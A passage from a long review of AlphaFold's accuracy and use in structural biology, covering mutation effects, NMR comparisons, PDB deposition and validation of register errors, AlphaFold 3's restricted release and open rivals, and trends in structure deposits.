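Other proteins can be missing as well. Terwilliger and colleagues cite PDB entry 7e1d, in which two copies of a protein exchange parts of their chains. AlphaFold2, given a single copy, folded it into a compact shape. Users can submit both partners together, but the results are less reliable than for single chains. Agarwal and McShan cite one test in which AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold-Multimer succeeded on 51% of 152 two-protein complexes, and another that reported a 63% success rate. In both tests, success appeared to depend on a strong evolutionary signal between the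 partners. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult to predict.

A separate score, ipTM, estimates whether AlphaFold-Multimer has fitted the chains together correctly. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a check of this score in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Researchers treated living cells with a chemical that links nearby residues, then identified the linked pairs. In predicted complexes with an ipTM above 0.85, these pairs were rarely too far apart for the chemical to link. Results varied widely between 0.55 and 0.85, so a prediction in that range needs independent evidence.

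### The effects of mutations

Many diseases result from a change to a single residue, so biologists wanted to know whether AlphaFold2 could predict what such a change does. DeepMind had warned that it had not validated the program for this. In an early test on three proteins in which a known mutation disrupts the packing of the main chain, AlphaFold2 missed the disruption each time, according to *GTExome*.

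Pak, Markhieva and colleagues ran a larger test in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability* (2023), using laboratory measurements of how much 1,154 mutations stabilised or destabilised 73 proteins. If AlphaFold2 had learned what makes a fold stable, its confidence score (pLDDT) should have dropped most for the most destabilising mutations. The correlation between the change in pLDDT at the mutated residue and the change in stability was only −0.17, so one accounted for about 3% of the variation in the other. When pLDDT was averaged over the whole protein, the correlation was 0.02. For 796 mutants of a fluorescent protein, the correlation with brightness was 0.17.

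AlphaFold2 may still have predicted the shapes of some mutants in these tests correctly. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* argues that many mutations make a protein less stable without changing its folded shape much. An unchanged prediction can therefore describe the folded protein correctly even if most copies in a cell are unfolded, so it is not evidence that the mutation is harmless.

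Predictions are more useful as input to programs that estimate the effects of mutations. *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* ran three such programs on 33 proteins and compared the results with measurements of 117,135 mutations. The programs did at least as well with AlphaFold2 models as with experimental structures, though less well in regions with a pLDDT below 50. This is only weak evidence about the quality of AlphaFold2's fine detail, because the programs are imprecise. Pak and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.59 or less between such programs' estimates and measured stability, even when the programs start from experimental structures.

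Where a mutation does change a protein's shape, the change is usually small and local. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, compared crystal structures of normal proteins with those of mutants that differed by one residue. The changes faded rapidly with distance from the mutation, so they would barely affect an r.m.s.d. over the whole protein. Liu and colleagues still describe mutant structures as difficult to predict. In *Predicting Relative Populations of Protein Conformations without a Physics Engine Using AlphaFold2* (2023), modified runs of AlphaFold2 on GM-CSF, an immune signalling protein, captured subtle changes in particular loops for most of the mutants tested, but missed the larger effect expected from one mutation.

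### Comparisons with proteins in solution

Nearly all of these tests use a crystal structure as the reference. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold2 mostly on crystal structures, so its predictions might not match proteins in solution. NMR provides a check because it measures proteins in solution and DeepMind did not use NMR structures in training. The argument that deposited structures contain errors is also strongest for NMR structures.

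In the 2020 CASP round, AlphaFold2 appeared to have failed on a target called T1029, where its prediction had a GDT_TS of about 47 against the experimental structure. The list of NMR signals used to determine that structure later turned out to lack many that were present in the raw data. When the original team recalculated the structure from a fuller list, the GDT_TS rose to 90. The team had used the prediction to guide this work, so the new agreement is not fully independent. But the original structure had also fitted its own NMR data poorly, which is good evidence that the error was in that structure.

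In *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, Fowler and Williamson (2022) extended the comparison to 904 human protein structures. Their program, ANSURR, calculates how rigid each part of a model should be and compares this with the rigidity implied by NMR measurements. On its scale from 0 to 200, the prediction scored at least 50 points higher than the NMR structure for 30% of the proteins and at least 50 points lower for 2%. The predictions usually scored higher because they had more hydrogen bonds, the weak links that hold helices and sheets together.

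However, the average lead of 28 points overstates the difference. Fowler and Williamson averaged the scores of all the models in each NMR entry. When they used only the best model from each entry, the lead shrank to 2 points. ANSURR also tests rigidity, not the position of each atom, so a good score does not rule out errors like the misplaced side chains in the crystal study.

Polycystin 2 was one of the proteins for which NMR did better than AlphaFold2. AlphaFold2 missed a short beta sheet, though the prediction's low average pLDDT of 66 was some warning of error. Agarwal and McShan suggest that the error may have occurred because the prediction left out calcium, which was bound to the protein in the experiment.

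Many of the 904 proteins may have had crystal structures, or relatives with crystal structures, in AlphaFold2's training set. In *Blind Assessment of Monomeric AlphaFold2 Protein Structure Models with Experimental NMR Data* (2023), Li, Spaman and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing nine small proteins with no such structures or relatives. For eight of them, the prediction and the NMR structure differed by 0.65 to 1.08 Å, which is within the uncertainty of the NMR models. For the ninth, they differed by 1.90 Å. In most cases the predictions fitted the raw NMR data nearly as well as the deposited structures did, and sometimes better.

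This is strong evidence that AlphaFold2 can predict small, unfamiliar proteins in solution, but only for their well-ordered parts. Li and colleagues compared the models only over residues that were well defined in both and had a pLDDT above 80. For one protein, that left 46 of 108 residues. Four of the nine proteins also showed signs of taking several shapes, and in those cases the prediction fit only part of the data.

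Tests with chemical cross-links suggest that the predictions also hold inside cells. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that, in one human cell line, confident models of proteins without an experimental structure were consistent with 92% of the links within single chains. For PDB structures, the figure was 89% to 99%. A cross-link shows only that two residues come fairly close together, so these results support the overall fold much more than the fine detail.

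Fowler and Williamson propose starting with a prediction, checking it against a quick set of NMR measurements, and determining a full structure only where the two disagree. Some laboratories now take distances directly from confident parts of a prediction to help interpret their spectra. In the test case in *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold* (2025), these distances helped researchers assign 76% of the signals they had picked to particular pairs of atoms. The resulting structure fits the NMR data well but is not an independent check on the prediction. Fowler and Williamson consider this acceptable because every NMR calculation already relies on some prior knowledge of protein structure.

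## Keeping predictions apart from measurements in archives and validation

Molecular viewers draw predicted and experimental structures with the same ribbons. A biologist therefore has to check the archive or the file to find out whether a structure was predicted or determined by experiment.

The PDB excluded computed models long before AlphaFold2. It moved the ones it held to a separate area in July 2002 and stopped accepting new ones in October 2006, according to RCSB PDB. Since then, depositors have had to base their coordinates substantially on measurements of a real sample. They have also had to submit diffraction data since 2008 and cryo-EM maps since 2016. These requirements are in the deposition policy of wwPDB (2025), the international partnership that runs the archive.

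The rule excludes models made without any measurement but allows experimental structures that began with a prediction. It is looser for "integrative" structures, which combine several kinds of evidence. The archive accepts these if they rest at least partly on experimental data and the depositors supply their starting models and modelling steps, so an integrative entry can take most of its atomic detail from predictions. Purely computed models can go to ModelArchive, a separate repository that mainly holds models described in papers.

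### Predictions on the PDB's US website

The archive still does not accept predictions, but its US website, RCSB.org, began showing them beside experimental structures in 2022. The site added 999,255 AlphaFold models and 1,106 predicted protein complexes to nearly 200,000 experimental entries. Burley, Bhikadiya and colleagues (2022), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*, explain that about 99% of the site's users are not structural biologists, and that many were frustrated to find no structure for their protein. Experimental structures cover only about 4% of the proteins of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a standard laboratory plant, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*.

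The site marks each experimental structure with a flask on a dark-blue background and each prediction with a computer screen on a cyan one. Searches leave out predictions unless the user turns them on. Burley and colleagues write that showing the two together does not mean they are equally accurate, and that users should prefer an experimental structure whenever one exists.

The default setting strongly affects what users see. When Burley and colleagues searched for relatives of one yeast protein, they found 17 experimental structures, all from yeast or *E. coli*. Turning on predictions added 67 results, including some for human proteins. By late 2025 the site had over 240,000 experimental structures and over a million predictions, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, so without the default, predictions would make up most of the results in many searches.

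### What the files record

A downloaded file does not include the icons, so it needs its own record of where the structure came from. AlphaFold writes pLDDT in the column for B-factors, so software can easily misread a prediction. ModelCIF, a file standard from 2018, avoids this by giving confidence scores their own fields. It extends the PDB's format, so the same programs can read the coordinates of predicted and experimental structures. It also has fields for the input data, the software and each modelling step. The AlphaFold Database and ModelArchive use it, and wwPDB's *Structure Predictors* urges other groups to do the same.

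A January 2026 update to ModelCIF added fields that newer prediction programs need. *ModelCIF Update* (Tauriello, Lill and colleagues, 2026) describes how a file can now hold PAE values for individual atoms as well as residues, because these programs also predict small molecules. A file can also record experimental evidence on whether the molecules in a predicted complex bind each other, which is useful because the existence of the complex is itself a hypothesis.

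wwPDB's *Enhanced Collection of Starting Models* (2023) introduced a category for the starting models used in experimental entries. It records whether the model was experimental or computed, and its source, such as the PDB or the AlphaFold Database. Depositors do not have to fill it in. According to wwPDB's data dictionary, the source appears in about 58% of all PDB entries, but many of the rest had no starting model to report.

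About 90% of structures solved by molecular replacement have a named starting model. Hill and Stein found that before AlphaFold's release, over 98% of the named models came from the PDB, and that afterwards about 9% came from AlphaFold. For structures without a named model, readers have to search the paper to learn whether the phases came from a prediction.

### How a wrong starting model can survive

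The source of the phases matters because of model bias. A map calculated with phases from the starting model may show density at the model's atoms even where the crystal has none. Refinement then fits the atoms to that density, and the next set of phases comes from the refined model, so a wrong loop can persist through many rounds.

A starting model does not bias a cryo-EM map in this way. But a coarse map may fit several models equally well, and the final structure then keeps whatever detail the prediction supplied. In *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, Hryc and Baker (2022) tried AlphaFold2 on standard test maps and three maps of viruses. They warn that AlphaFold2 can lead to incorrect structures if researchers do not check them against the data.

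Good diffraction data limit the bias. In the comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues, maps calculated with the help of predictions still clearly contradicted 7% of the predicted side chains. But maps at a resolution of 3 Å or worse contain less information that could contradict a prediction.

A crystallographer can check a doubtful loop by deleting it, refining the rest of the model and calculating an "omit map". If density for the loop reappears, the loop's own contribution to the phases is unlikely to have produced it. The check is imperfect because nearby atoms may have shifted to fit a wrong loop during earlier refinement, and their positions can still influence the map. It also requires the rest of the model to be mostly right. In a coarse map, the density may be too weak to show whether the loop is correct.

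R-free uses data held back from refinement, but it is a single average for the whole structure, so a local error barely changes it. PDB entry 4wce, a bacterial large ribosomal subunit, has an R-free of 0.246 at 3.5 Å, within the most common range for the archive. Yet *DoubleHelix*, which describes a validation program, reports probable register errors in two of its proteins and one of its RNA molecules. In a register error, the chain follows roughly the right path, but a stretch of residues is shifted by one or more positions in the sequence. The researchers corrected the two proteins using models from the AlphaFold Database.

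Geometry checks look for clashing atoms, distorted bonds and unusual side-chain shapes. They are a poor test of a structure that began as a prediction, because AlphaFold2's confident predictions usually have excellent geometry even where they are wrong. Refinement programs also push bond lengths and angles towards their ideal values. Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors*, stress that a property used to build a model should not also be used to validate it. They found only slightly more geometry problems in stretches with suspected register errors than in random stretches of the same models.

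Local-fit scores compare each residue with the density around it, so they can reveal errors that have little effect on R-free. Chojnowski (2022), in *Sequence-assignment validation in cryo-EM models with checkMySequence*, introduced a related program that looks for register errors. It estimates from the density which amino acid is likely at each position and compares the result with the sequence. All such methods are less sensitive where the map is blurred, which is also where people make the most mistakes. In crystallography, the map may also be biased toward the model.

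### Using predictions to find errors in experimental structures

A prediction made without the experimental map can help in these blurred regions. *Using deep-learning predictions of inter-residue distances for model validation* (Sánchez Rodríguez, Chojnowski and colleagues, 2022) describes conkit-validate, a program that uses AlphaFold2 to find register errors. For each pair of residues, AlphaFold2 estimates the probabilities of a range of distances. The program adds up the probabilities for distances up to 8 Å and keeps the most likely contacts, half as many as there are residues in the chain. It then aligns these with the contacts in the deposited model, shifting parts of the sequence to match as many as possible.

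Suppose AlphaFold2 predicts that residue 45 touches residue 80, 46 touches 79, and so on along two neighbouring strands. If the modeller has shifted the first strand by one residue, the deposited model will instead show contacts between 46 and 80, and 47 and 79. The two sets of contacts match best when the program shifts the first strand back by one. When at least five consecutive residues need such a shift, the program flags them and suggests the correction. It discards the warning if AlphaFold2's confidence in that region is low, if there are too few contacts, or if the predicted and deposited structures have very different shapes there.

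The team tested the alignment method on models submitted to three cryo-EM modelling challenges. The method found 71 of 76 known register errors (93%) and suggested the right correction for all 71. The paper gives a rate of 87%, which does not match its own counts. The five errors the method missed each involved fewer than ten residues, and it raised only six false alarms. It found none of the 12 modelling errors of other kinds, though a separate classifier in the program can detect some of these.

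In 2024 Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues ran the program on 16,662 PDB entries with resolutions between 3 and 5 Å. It flagged possible register errors in 2,954 of them (18%), although the suspect residues made up only 2.3% of the total. Two thirds of the suspected errors were shifts of a single residue. Cryo-EM structures had more suspected errors than crystal structures at the same stated resolution, but the gap had narrowed in recent years.

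Better structures of the same proteins supported most of the warnings that the team could check. For 403 warnings, the PDB also contained a crystal structure of the identical sequence at 2.5 Å or better, and in 350 of these cases (87%) the program found no error in the better structure. AlphaFold2 was probably trained on many of these better structures, so the program may do worse on proteins that lack one, though this does not make the coarse structures any less likely to be wrong.

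The team also applied the suggested corrections, and the local fit to the density improved in about 80% of cases for both crystallography and cryo-EM. A comparison with Chojnowski's program gave less support, as that program flagged only 90 of the 1,556 suspected errors it could in principle have detected. Its lower sensitivity in blurred maps probably explains part of the difference. Conkit-validate had initially detected 70% of the errors that only Chojnowski's program reported, but discarded them to avoid false alarms.

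Some of the warnings were wrong because the protein has more than one shape. In one crystal of calcineurin, a human enzyme, two copies of the protein have different arrangements at one end, and the density supports both. The program flagged the less common arrangement, and its proposed correction fitted the density worse. For a small anticoagulant protein from ticks, two crystal structures and two NMR structures agreed with one another but not with AlphaFold2's prediction, which was either wrong or showed another possible shape.

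The errors also vary in importance. *Sequence-assignment validation in protein crystal structure models with checkMySequence* examines three in detail. None of them affected the original papers' conclusions, which may be why nobody had noticed them. Others are much larger. In a 4.2 Å structure of a protein that viruses use against bacterial defences, all 326 residues appear to be shifted by ten places. Three years later, another group deposited a 2.57 Å structure with the correct register, apparently without mentioning the earlier mistake.

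Finding an error does not automatically correct the archive. Since 2018 the original depositors have been able to replace an entry's coordinates without changing its identifier. Other researchers can re-refine the same data and deposit their version as a new entry, but wwPDB requires a peer-reviewed paper describing it.

The program is also less useful when a structure began with an AlphaFold prediction. If the prediction has a register error and the crystallographer keeps the error, conkit-validate will probably find no disagreement. A method based on the density would then be a better check. Depositors therefore have a practical reason to name their starting model, because others can then tell which checks are independent of it.

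### Whether structures that cite AlphaFold are worse

If wrong predictions often survived refinement, or made crystallographers less careful, the resulting structures might fit the diffraction data less well. Sun and colleagues compared the R-free values of structures whose papers cited AlphaFold2 with those of other structures from the same period and from before its release. The first group had worse R-free values and worse resolution on average, but at equal resolution the difference in R-free disappeared (P = 0.980).

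R-free normally gets worse as resolution does, so a group's average R-free can change with its mix of resolutions. Suppose a typical R-free is 0.20 at 2 Å and 0.26 at 3 Å, whether or not the team used AlphaFold2. If 80% of the structures that do not cite AlphaFold2 are at 2 Å and the rest are at 3 Å, their average is 0.212. If the structures that cite it are split equally between the two resolutions, their average is 0.23, even though AlphaFold2 has made no structure worse.

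Resolution depends mainly on the crystal and the X-ray measurement, which both come before phasing, so a poor starting model can't explain the coarser diffraction data. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers used AlphaFold2 more often on difficult proteins, which tend to give poor crystals. This fits the evidence from molecular replacement, where predictions helped most with proteins that had no solved relative.

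Another possible explanation is that a team that can use a prediction to solve a structure from a poor crystal may stop trying to grow a better one. The resulting structure would have worse resolution but a normal R-free for that resolution, so the comparison would not reveal the loss. R-free applies only to diffraction data, so the comparison also leaves out cryo-EM, where citations of AlphaFold2 are most common. R-free is also insensitive to local errors, so the result is better evidence against a general decline in quality than against an increase in misplaced side chains or short register errors.

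### Guidance for authors and reviewers

In their 2023 editorial, Read and colleagues called for more education about what predictions can and can't do. EMBL-EBI's training pages teach users to read pLDDT and PAE together. Read and colleagues also wrote that three crystallography journals welcomed papers on prediction methods and their uses, but that a paper on a new structure had to add to biological understanding. Using a prediction for molecular replacement was already too routine to count as a contribution in itself. They did not specify which confidence scores or details of the starting model authors should report.

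For experimental structures, wwPDB encourages editors and referees to ask for the archive's validation report when authors submit a paper. Reviewers can't get unreleased coordinates from the archive, so without the report they may have little more to judge than the manuscript's own figures and tables.

Tauriello and colleagues ask depositors of computed models to list the software, its version and the main settings. For a predicted complex, they also ask for the number of copies of each molecule and a confidence score for the surfaces where the molecules touch, because disordered regions elsewhere can distort an overall score. For a drug-like molecule in a protein, they recommend providing any experimental evidence of binding and several quality measures, since no single measure is generally accepted.

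## AlphaFold 3, its successors and disputes over access, from 2024

AlphaFold2 predicts the structures of proteins only, but proteins do much of their work while bound to something else, such as DNA, a metal ion or a drug. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, published a successor that predicts all of these together. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that takes the sequences of any proteins, DNA and RNA, along with the chemical formulas of any small molecules, and returns one structure for the whole complex.

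The main test for small molecules used PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–ligand structures released in 2021 or later. Abramson and colleagues superimposed the predicted and measured pockets and counted a prediction as successful if the ligand's r.m.s.d. was below 2 Å. AlphaFold 3 clearly beat standard docking programs such as Vina, even though those programs had the advantage of starting from the measured protein structure, with the pocket already shaped to fit the ligand.

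AlphaFold 3 also outperformed a specialised program on proteins bound to DNA or RNA, and it outperformed AlphaFold-Multimer on complexes of several proteins. It was weaker on RNA alone, where it fell short of the best CASP entry, which had help from human experts. It was also weaker on chains of several sugars attached to proteins, succeeding in 42% of cases.

### Building a structure from noise

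AlphaFold2's last step places each residue as a unit and then rotates its side chain. This works for the twenty amino acids but not for an arbitrary drug, so AlphaFold 3 places individual atoms by diffusion, a technique also used to generate images. DeepMind trained the network by moving the atoms of known structures by random amounts and having it recover their true positions. The network learned local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small displacements and the overall arrangement from large ones. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and corrects them in steps. Abramson and colleagues usually generated 25 structures for each complex and kept the highest-ranked one.

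Each AlphaFold 3 run produces one of many plausible structures, and its details look realistic even where the predicted positions are uncertain. This is a problem for protein segments with no fixed shape. AlphaFold2 usually draws them as loose, obviously unrealistic loops, but AlphaFold 3 may draw them as compact, well-formed structures that do not exist.

To discourage AlphaFold 3 from inventing structure, DeepMind added AlphaFold-Multimer predictions to the training data, so that the new model would learn to draw loose loops too. DeepMind also ranked structures higher if more of their surface was exposed. These measures greatly reduced the invented structure but did not eliminate it. The invented parts usually have very low pLDDT confidence scores, which a user who looks only at the picture may miss.

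AlphaFold 3 also makes chemical errors. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and often only one fits a given protein. AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of the PoseBusters predictions, even though the ranking penalised such mistakes. It sometimes places atoms, or even whole chains, on top of one another. Like AlphaFold2, it has difficulty with proteins that change shape. Cereblon, a protein that several drugs bind, is open when empty and closed when bound to one of them, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases.

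### Publication without the code

DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code in 2021, and outsiders used it to build tools such as ColabFold. The AlphaFold 3 paper came with only a web server and pseudocode, an outline that programmers would have to turn into working software. The server limited each user to ten predictions a day, offered only a fixed list of small molecules and was closed to commercial use.

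These limits mattered little to a biologist studying one pair of proteins. But outsiders could not test the program on new drug-like molecules, although the paper presented modelling such molecules as one of its main abilities. Repeating the PoseBusters test would have taken one user about six weeks, even if the server had accepted every molecule in it. When Chakravarty and colleagues used the server for their study of fold-switching proteins, they could fully model only 115 of the 165 interactions they needed.

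Six days after *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper, ten scientists sent the journal an open letter. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued that the paper disclosed about as much as a company announcement. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version before publishing it.

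After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal considers biosecurity, among other things, when deciding whether a paper must include code. Biosecurity does not explain this case well, because John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. In a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind said that a server balanced access for research against protecting its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

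DeepMind released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, about six months after the paper. The code can't make predictions without the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that only non-commercial organisations, such as universities and government bodies, may use the weights or the predictions made with them. Researchers must apply for the weights, and DeepMind decides each request at its discretion.

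The code was also limited to non-commercial use at first. Its accompanying page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, now gives a licence that allows commercial use, but the weights remain restricted. A company would therefore have to train its own version, and the release does not include the training code (Drug Discovery Online, 2025).

Academic researchers can now run AlphaFold 3 on their own molecules and count its mistakes, but finding out what it has learned is harder. For AlphaFold2, Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University wrote a trainable copy, OpenFold, and retrained it without parts of the training data. A version trained only on helices could still predict the rough geometry of sheets, so the network had learned something more general than the shapes in its training data. Researchers had to rebuild AlphaFold 3's training process before they could do the same with it.

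Many biologists used the server despite its limits. DeepMind counted more than eight million predictions on it by November 2025.

### Open versions and company models

Several groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. One of the most widely used was Boltz, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026) reports more than five million downloads, about 100,000 users, and adoption by companies including Pfizer and GSK. Companies could run Boltz-2 on their own computers for free.

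The developers then founded a company, which began charging in 2026 for newer models that it did not release. By November, six of the world's 20 largest drug companies were paying customers.

OpenFold3 comes from the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit consortium of academic groups and companies. It released a preview in 2025, which it says was the only open model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules. In 2026 it also released the training data and training code, so other groups can now run retraining experiments that AlphaFold 3's release does not support. The consortium describes OpenFold3 as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks, but says the model still needs to improve on antibodies bound to their targets.

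*Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* introduced RosettaFold-3, another open model, which deals with the handedness of molecules better than earlier ones and narrows the gap to AlphaFold 3. In May 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, also an open model, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that also predicts how strongly a molecule binds. Scientific American reports that the system's results impressed scientists in the field, but that the 27-page technical report contains little information on how to reproduce them.

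| Model | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Code for any use; weights on request, for non-commercial use only |
| Boltz-2 | Free model that companies can run themselves |
| OpenFold3 | Code, weights and training data, for any use |
| RosettaFold-3 | Code, weights and curated training data |
| ESMFold2 | Open model |
| Boltz's newer models | Paid access |
| IsoDDE | A technical report, but no model |

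By late 2026, laboratories and companies no longer needed DeepMind's permission to predict the structure of a protein with a drug bound to it, but they could not use or independently check the model with the best reported results.

### Tests on unfamiliar complexes

PoseBusters is a weak test of how well AlphaFold 3 handles unfamiliar proteins. Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version on structures released up to September 2019, so its training data did not include the test structures. But they kept test proteins that resembled ones in that data. A success could therefore mean placing a new molecule in a pocket that was well represented in training, which is easier than the task a chemist faces with a new target.

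Škrinjar and colleagues designed a 2025 benchmark, Runs N' Poses, to measure this difference by grouping protein–ligand structures by their similarity to the training data. Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the group least similar to that data. This implies that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on fewer than half of those structures. The company had an interest in making its older model look weak, but an outside group designed the test, and anyone with access to AlphaFold 3's weights can check that model's score.

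The gap between models was wider for antibodies. Isomorphic Labs tested the models on 334 examples with little similarity to the training data, and counted only very accurate predictions of the surfaces where the antibody and its target touch as successes. IsoDDE succeeded 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. These ratios imply that AlphaFold 3 succeeded in at most about 43% of cases and Boltz-2 in at most about 5%.

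By these ratios, AlphaFold 3 also succeeded nearly nine times as often as Boltz-2. Nexithon Technologies writes that Boltz's open models matched AlphaFold 3 on key tasks, but they evidently did not match its accuracy in antibody prediction. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions kept improving up to 1,000 separate runs, 200 times the usual number, so a laboratory with few processors will get worse results from the same model.

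In the test of 92 fold-switching proteins, AlphaFold 3 predicted both folds for only seven, fewer than AlphaFold2 did on standard settings. Chakravarty and colleagues had given it the proteins' binding partners where the server allowed. Unfamiliar structures do not explain all the errors, because 78 of the 92 pairs of folds were probably in its training data.

Some newer models are designed to predict a protein's range of shapes directly. *BioEmu2* (Noé, 2026) describes one trained partly on simulations of molecular motion. Its structure predictions are about as accurate as those of the best open models, and its estimates of the energy difference between shapes are typically within about 1 kcal/mol of the simulated values. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes about fivefold. The simulations may also differ from the real protein.

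### Measuring structures to train models

Models probably need more experimental structures to do better on unfamiliar drugs. Unlike a protein, a synthetic drug has no evolutionary relatives to compare, so a model has to learn how drugs bind mainly from measured examples. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that only about 2% of the protein structures in the public databases used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 are paired with molecules. That figure presumably counts only drug-like molecules, since far more PDB entries contain some kind of ligand.

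AlphaFold 3's training showed signs of this shortage. Some of its abilities peaked early and then declined while others were still improving. Abramson and colleagues think the network was probably overfitting, or learning the quirks of a small number of examples, a problem that more computing alone would not have solved. They changed how often each type of data appeared in training and stopped at a point that balanced the different abilities.

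IsoDDE could be a counterexample if its gains came from a better method applied to the same data. But it may have been trained on private measurements, and Isomorphic Labs has published too little about the system for outsiders to tell.

Drug companies hold many unpublished structures. Five companies are training OpenFold3 on theirs through a shared platform that keeps each company's data secret. This could produce a better model for those companies, but it adds no structures to the PDB.

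OpenBind is a public programme that measures how small molecules bind to proteins, mainly to supply data for AI models. In *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, Colbert (2026) describes its August 2026 release of an open model, OpenBind-0, and 717 new ligand-bound structures for testing predictions. The test set is larger than PoseBusters, but its coverage of unfamiliar pockets depends on how many different proteins it includes. Once developers train on these structures, they will need new ones for a fair test.

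Earlier crystallographers usually chose a protein because its structure would answer a biological question. A programme that produces training data can instead choose a protein and ligand because current models predict them badly, even if nobody is particularly interested in that pair.

### Predicted complexes in the AlphaFold Database

The AlphaFold Database contained only single chains until March 2026, when it added 1.75 million predicted homodimers (pairs of identical proteins). Han, Tsenkov and colleagues describe in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures* how they selected these from about 31 million predictions covering the protein sets of 4,777 organisms. They used AlphaFold-Multimer rather than AlphaFold 3, perhaps partly because AlphaFold 3's predictions are for non-commercial use only, while the database allows any use.

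pLDDT is not enough to judge a pair, because two perfectly folded proteins may never meet in a cell. Han and colleagues used ipSAE, a score from 0 to 1 based on the predicted aligned error between the two chains. The score depends on which chain serves as the reference, so they calculated it both ways and kept the lower value. To enter the database, a pair needed an ipSAE of at least 0.6, an average pLDDT of at least 70, and no more than ten clashes between backbone atoms. About 7% of the homodimers passed.

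| Label on the website | ipSAE | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Very high confidence | 0.8 or more | 972,625 |
| Confident | 0.7 to 0.8 | 438,879 |
| Low confidence | 0.6 to 0.7 | 342,738 |

The paper calls all of these entries high-confidence, but the website labels a fifth of them low-confidence. Users should follow the website's labels.

Han and colleagues tested the ipSAE cut-off on 1,968 homodimers and 2,211 single proteins from the PDB, all released after AlphaFold-Multimer's training data ended. Of the proteins that passed, 86% were real homodimers, but the cut-off missed about a third of the homodimers. The 86% may not hold for the whole database, because the test proteins were not typical of the rest. The test results imply that nearly 10% of the single proteins passed, which is more than the share of all homodimer predictions that entered the database.

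The database does not yet include pairs of different proteins, which are often more interesting to biologists. Han and colleagues predicted 7.6 million of them, but fewer than 1% met the same criteria. Those that did tended to be two proteins of similar length and sequence, so the cut-offs seem to favour pairs that resemble homodimers. The team is working on better criteria before releasing these predictions. In *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, EMBL also announced a bulk download of 18 million lower-confidence homodimers for researchers who want to apply their own cut-offs.

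## Why laboratories kept determining structures

Hill and Stein analysed 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and March 2024 and found that laboratories deposited them at the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 as before it, or slightly faster. The rate should have fallen if laboratories had begun to rely on predictions in place of experiments. Laboratories also published about as many papers on new structures as before, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

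The PDB's raw count for those years is much higher, at 97,225. A laboratory testing one protein against many possible drugs may deposit hundreds of nearly identical structures on the same day. Hill and Stein wanted to measure effort, so they counted each batch once. They also left out proteins of the Covid-19 virus and entries that contain no protein. The result barely changed when they included the Covid-19 structures, and the raw count did not fall either.

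The series stops in March 2024, although the data run for another year. Laboratories can keep a structure private for up to 12 months after depositing it, so many structures deposited in that last year were not yet public. Including that year would have produced a false drop at the end of the series.

In 2022 and 2023, laboratories were depositing structures from new measurements as well as old ones. Most PDB entries give the date on which the team collected its data, and near the end of the series, over 60% of the deposits with a date had data collected after AlphaFold's release. Some of these projects could have begun before the release, because a team has to make and purify a protein before it can measure it, but those teams still went ahead with the measurement when a free prediction was available.

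### Deposits up to 2026

Old projects can't explain the more recent totals. Laboratories deposited a record 20,974 structures in 2025 (RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*), up from 2,940 in 2000 (wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year*). The archive passed 250,000 entries in March 2026 (wwPDB's *2026 News*).

An announcement in RCSB PDB's *New Features* (2025) credits the record to cryo-EM, high-throughput crystallography, AI-driven modelling tools and a tradition of open data, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. High-throughput crystallography also produces the large batches that Hill and Stein counted only once, so the record probably overstates growth in the number of separate projects.

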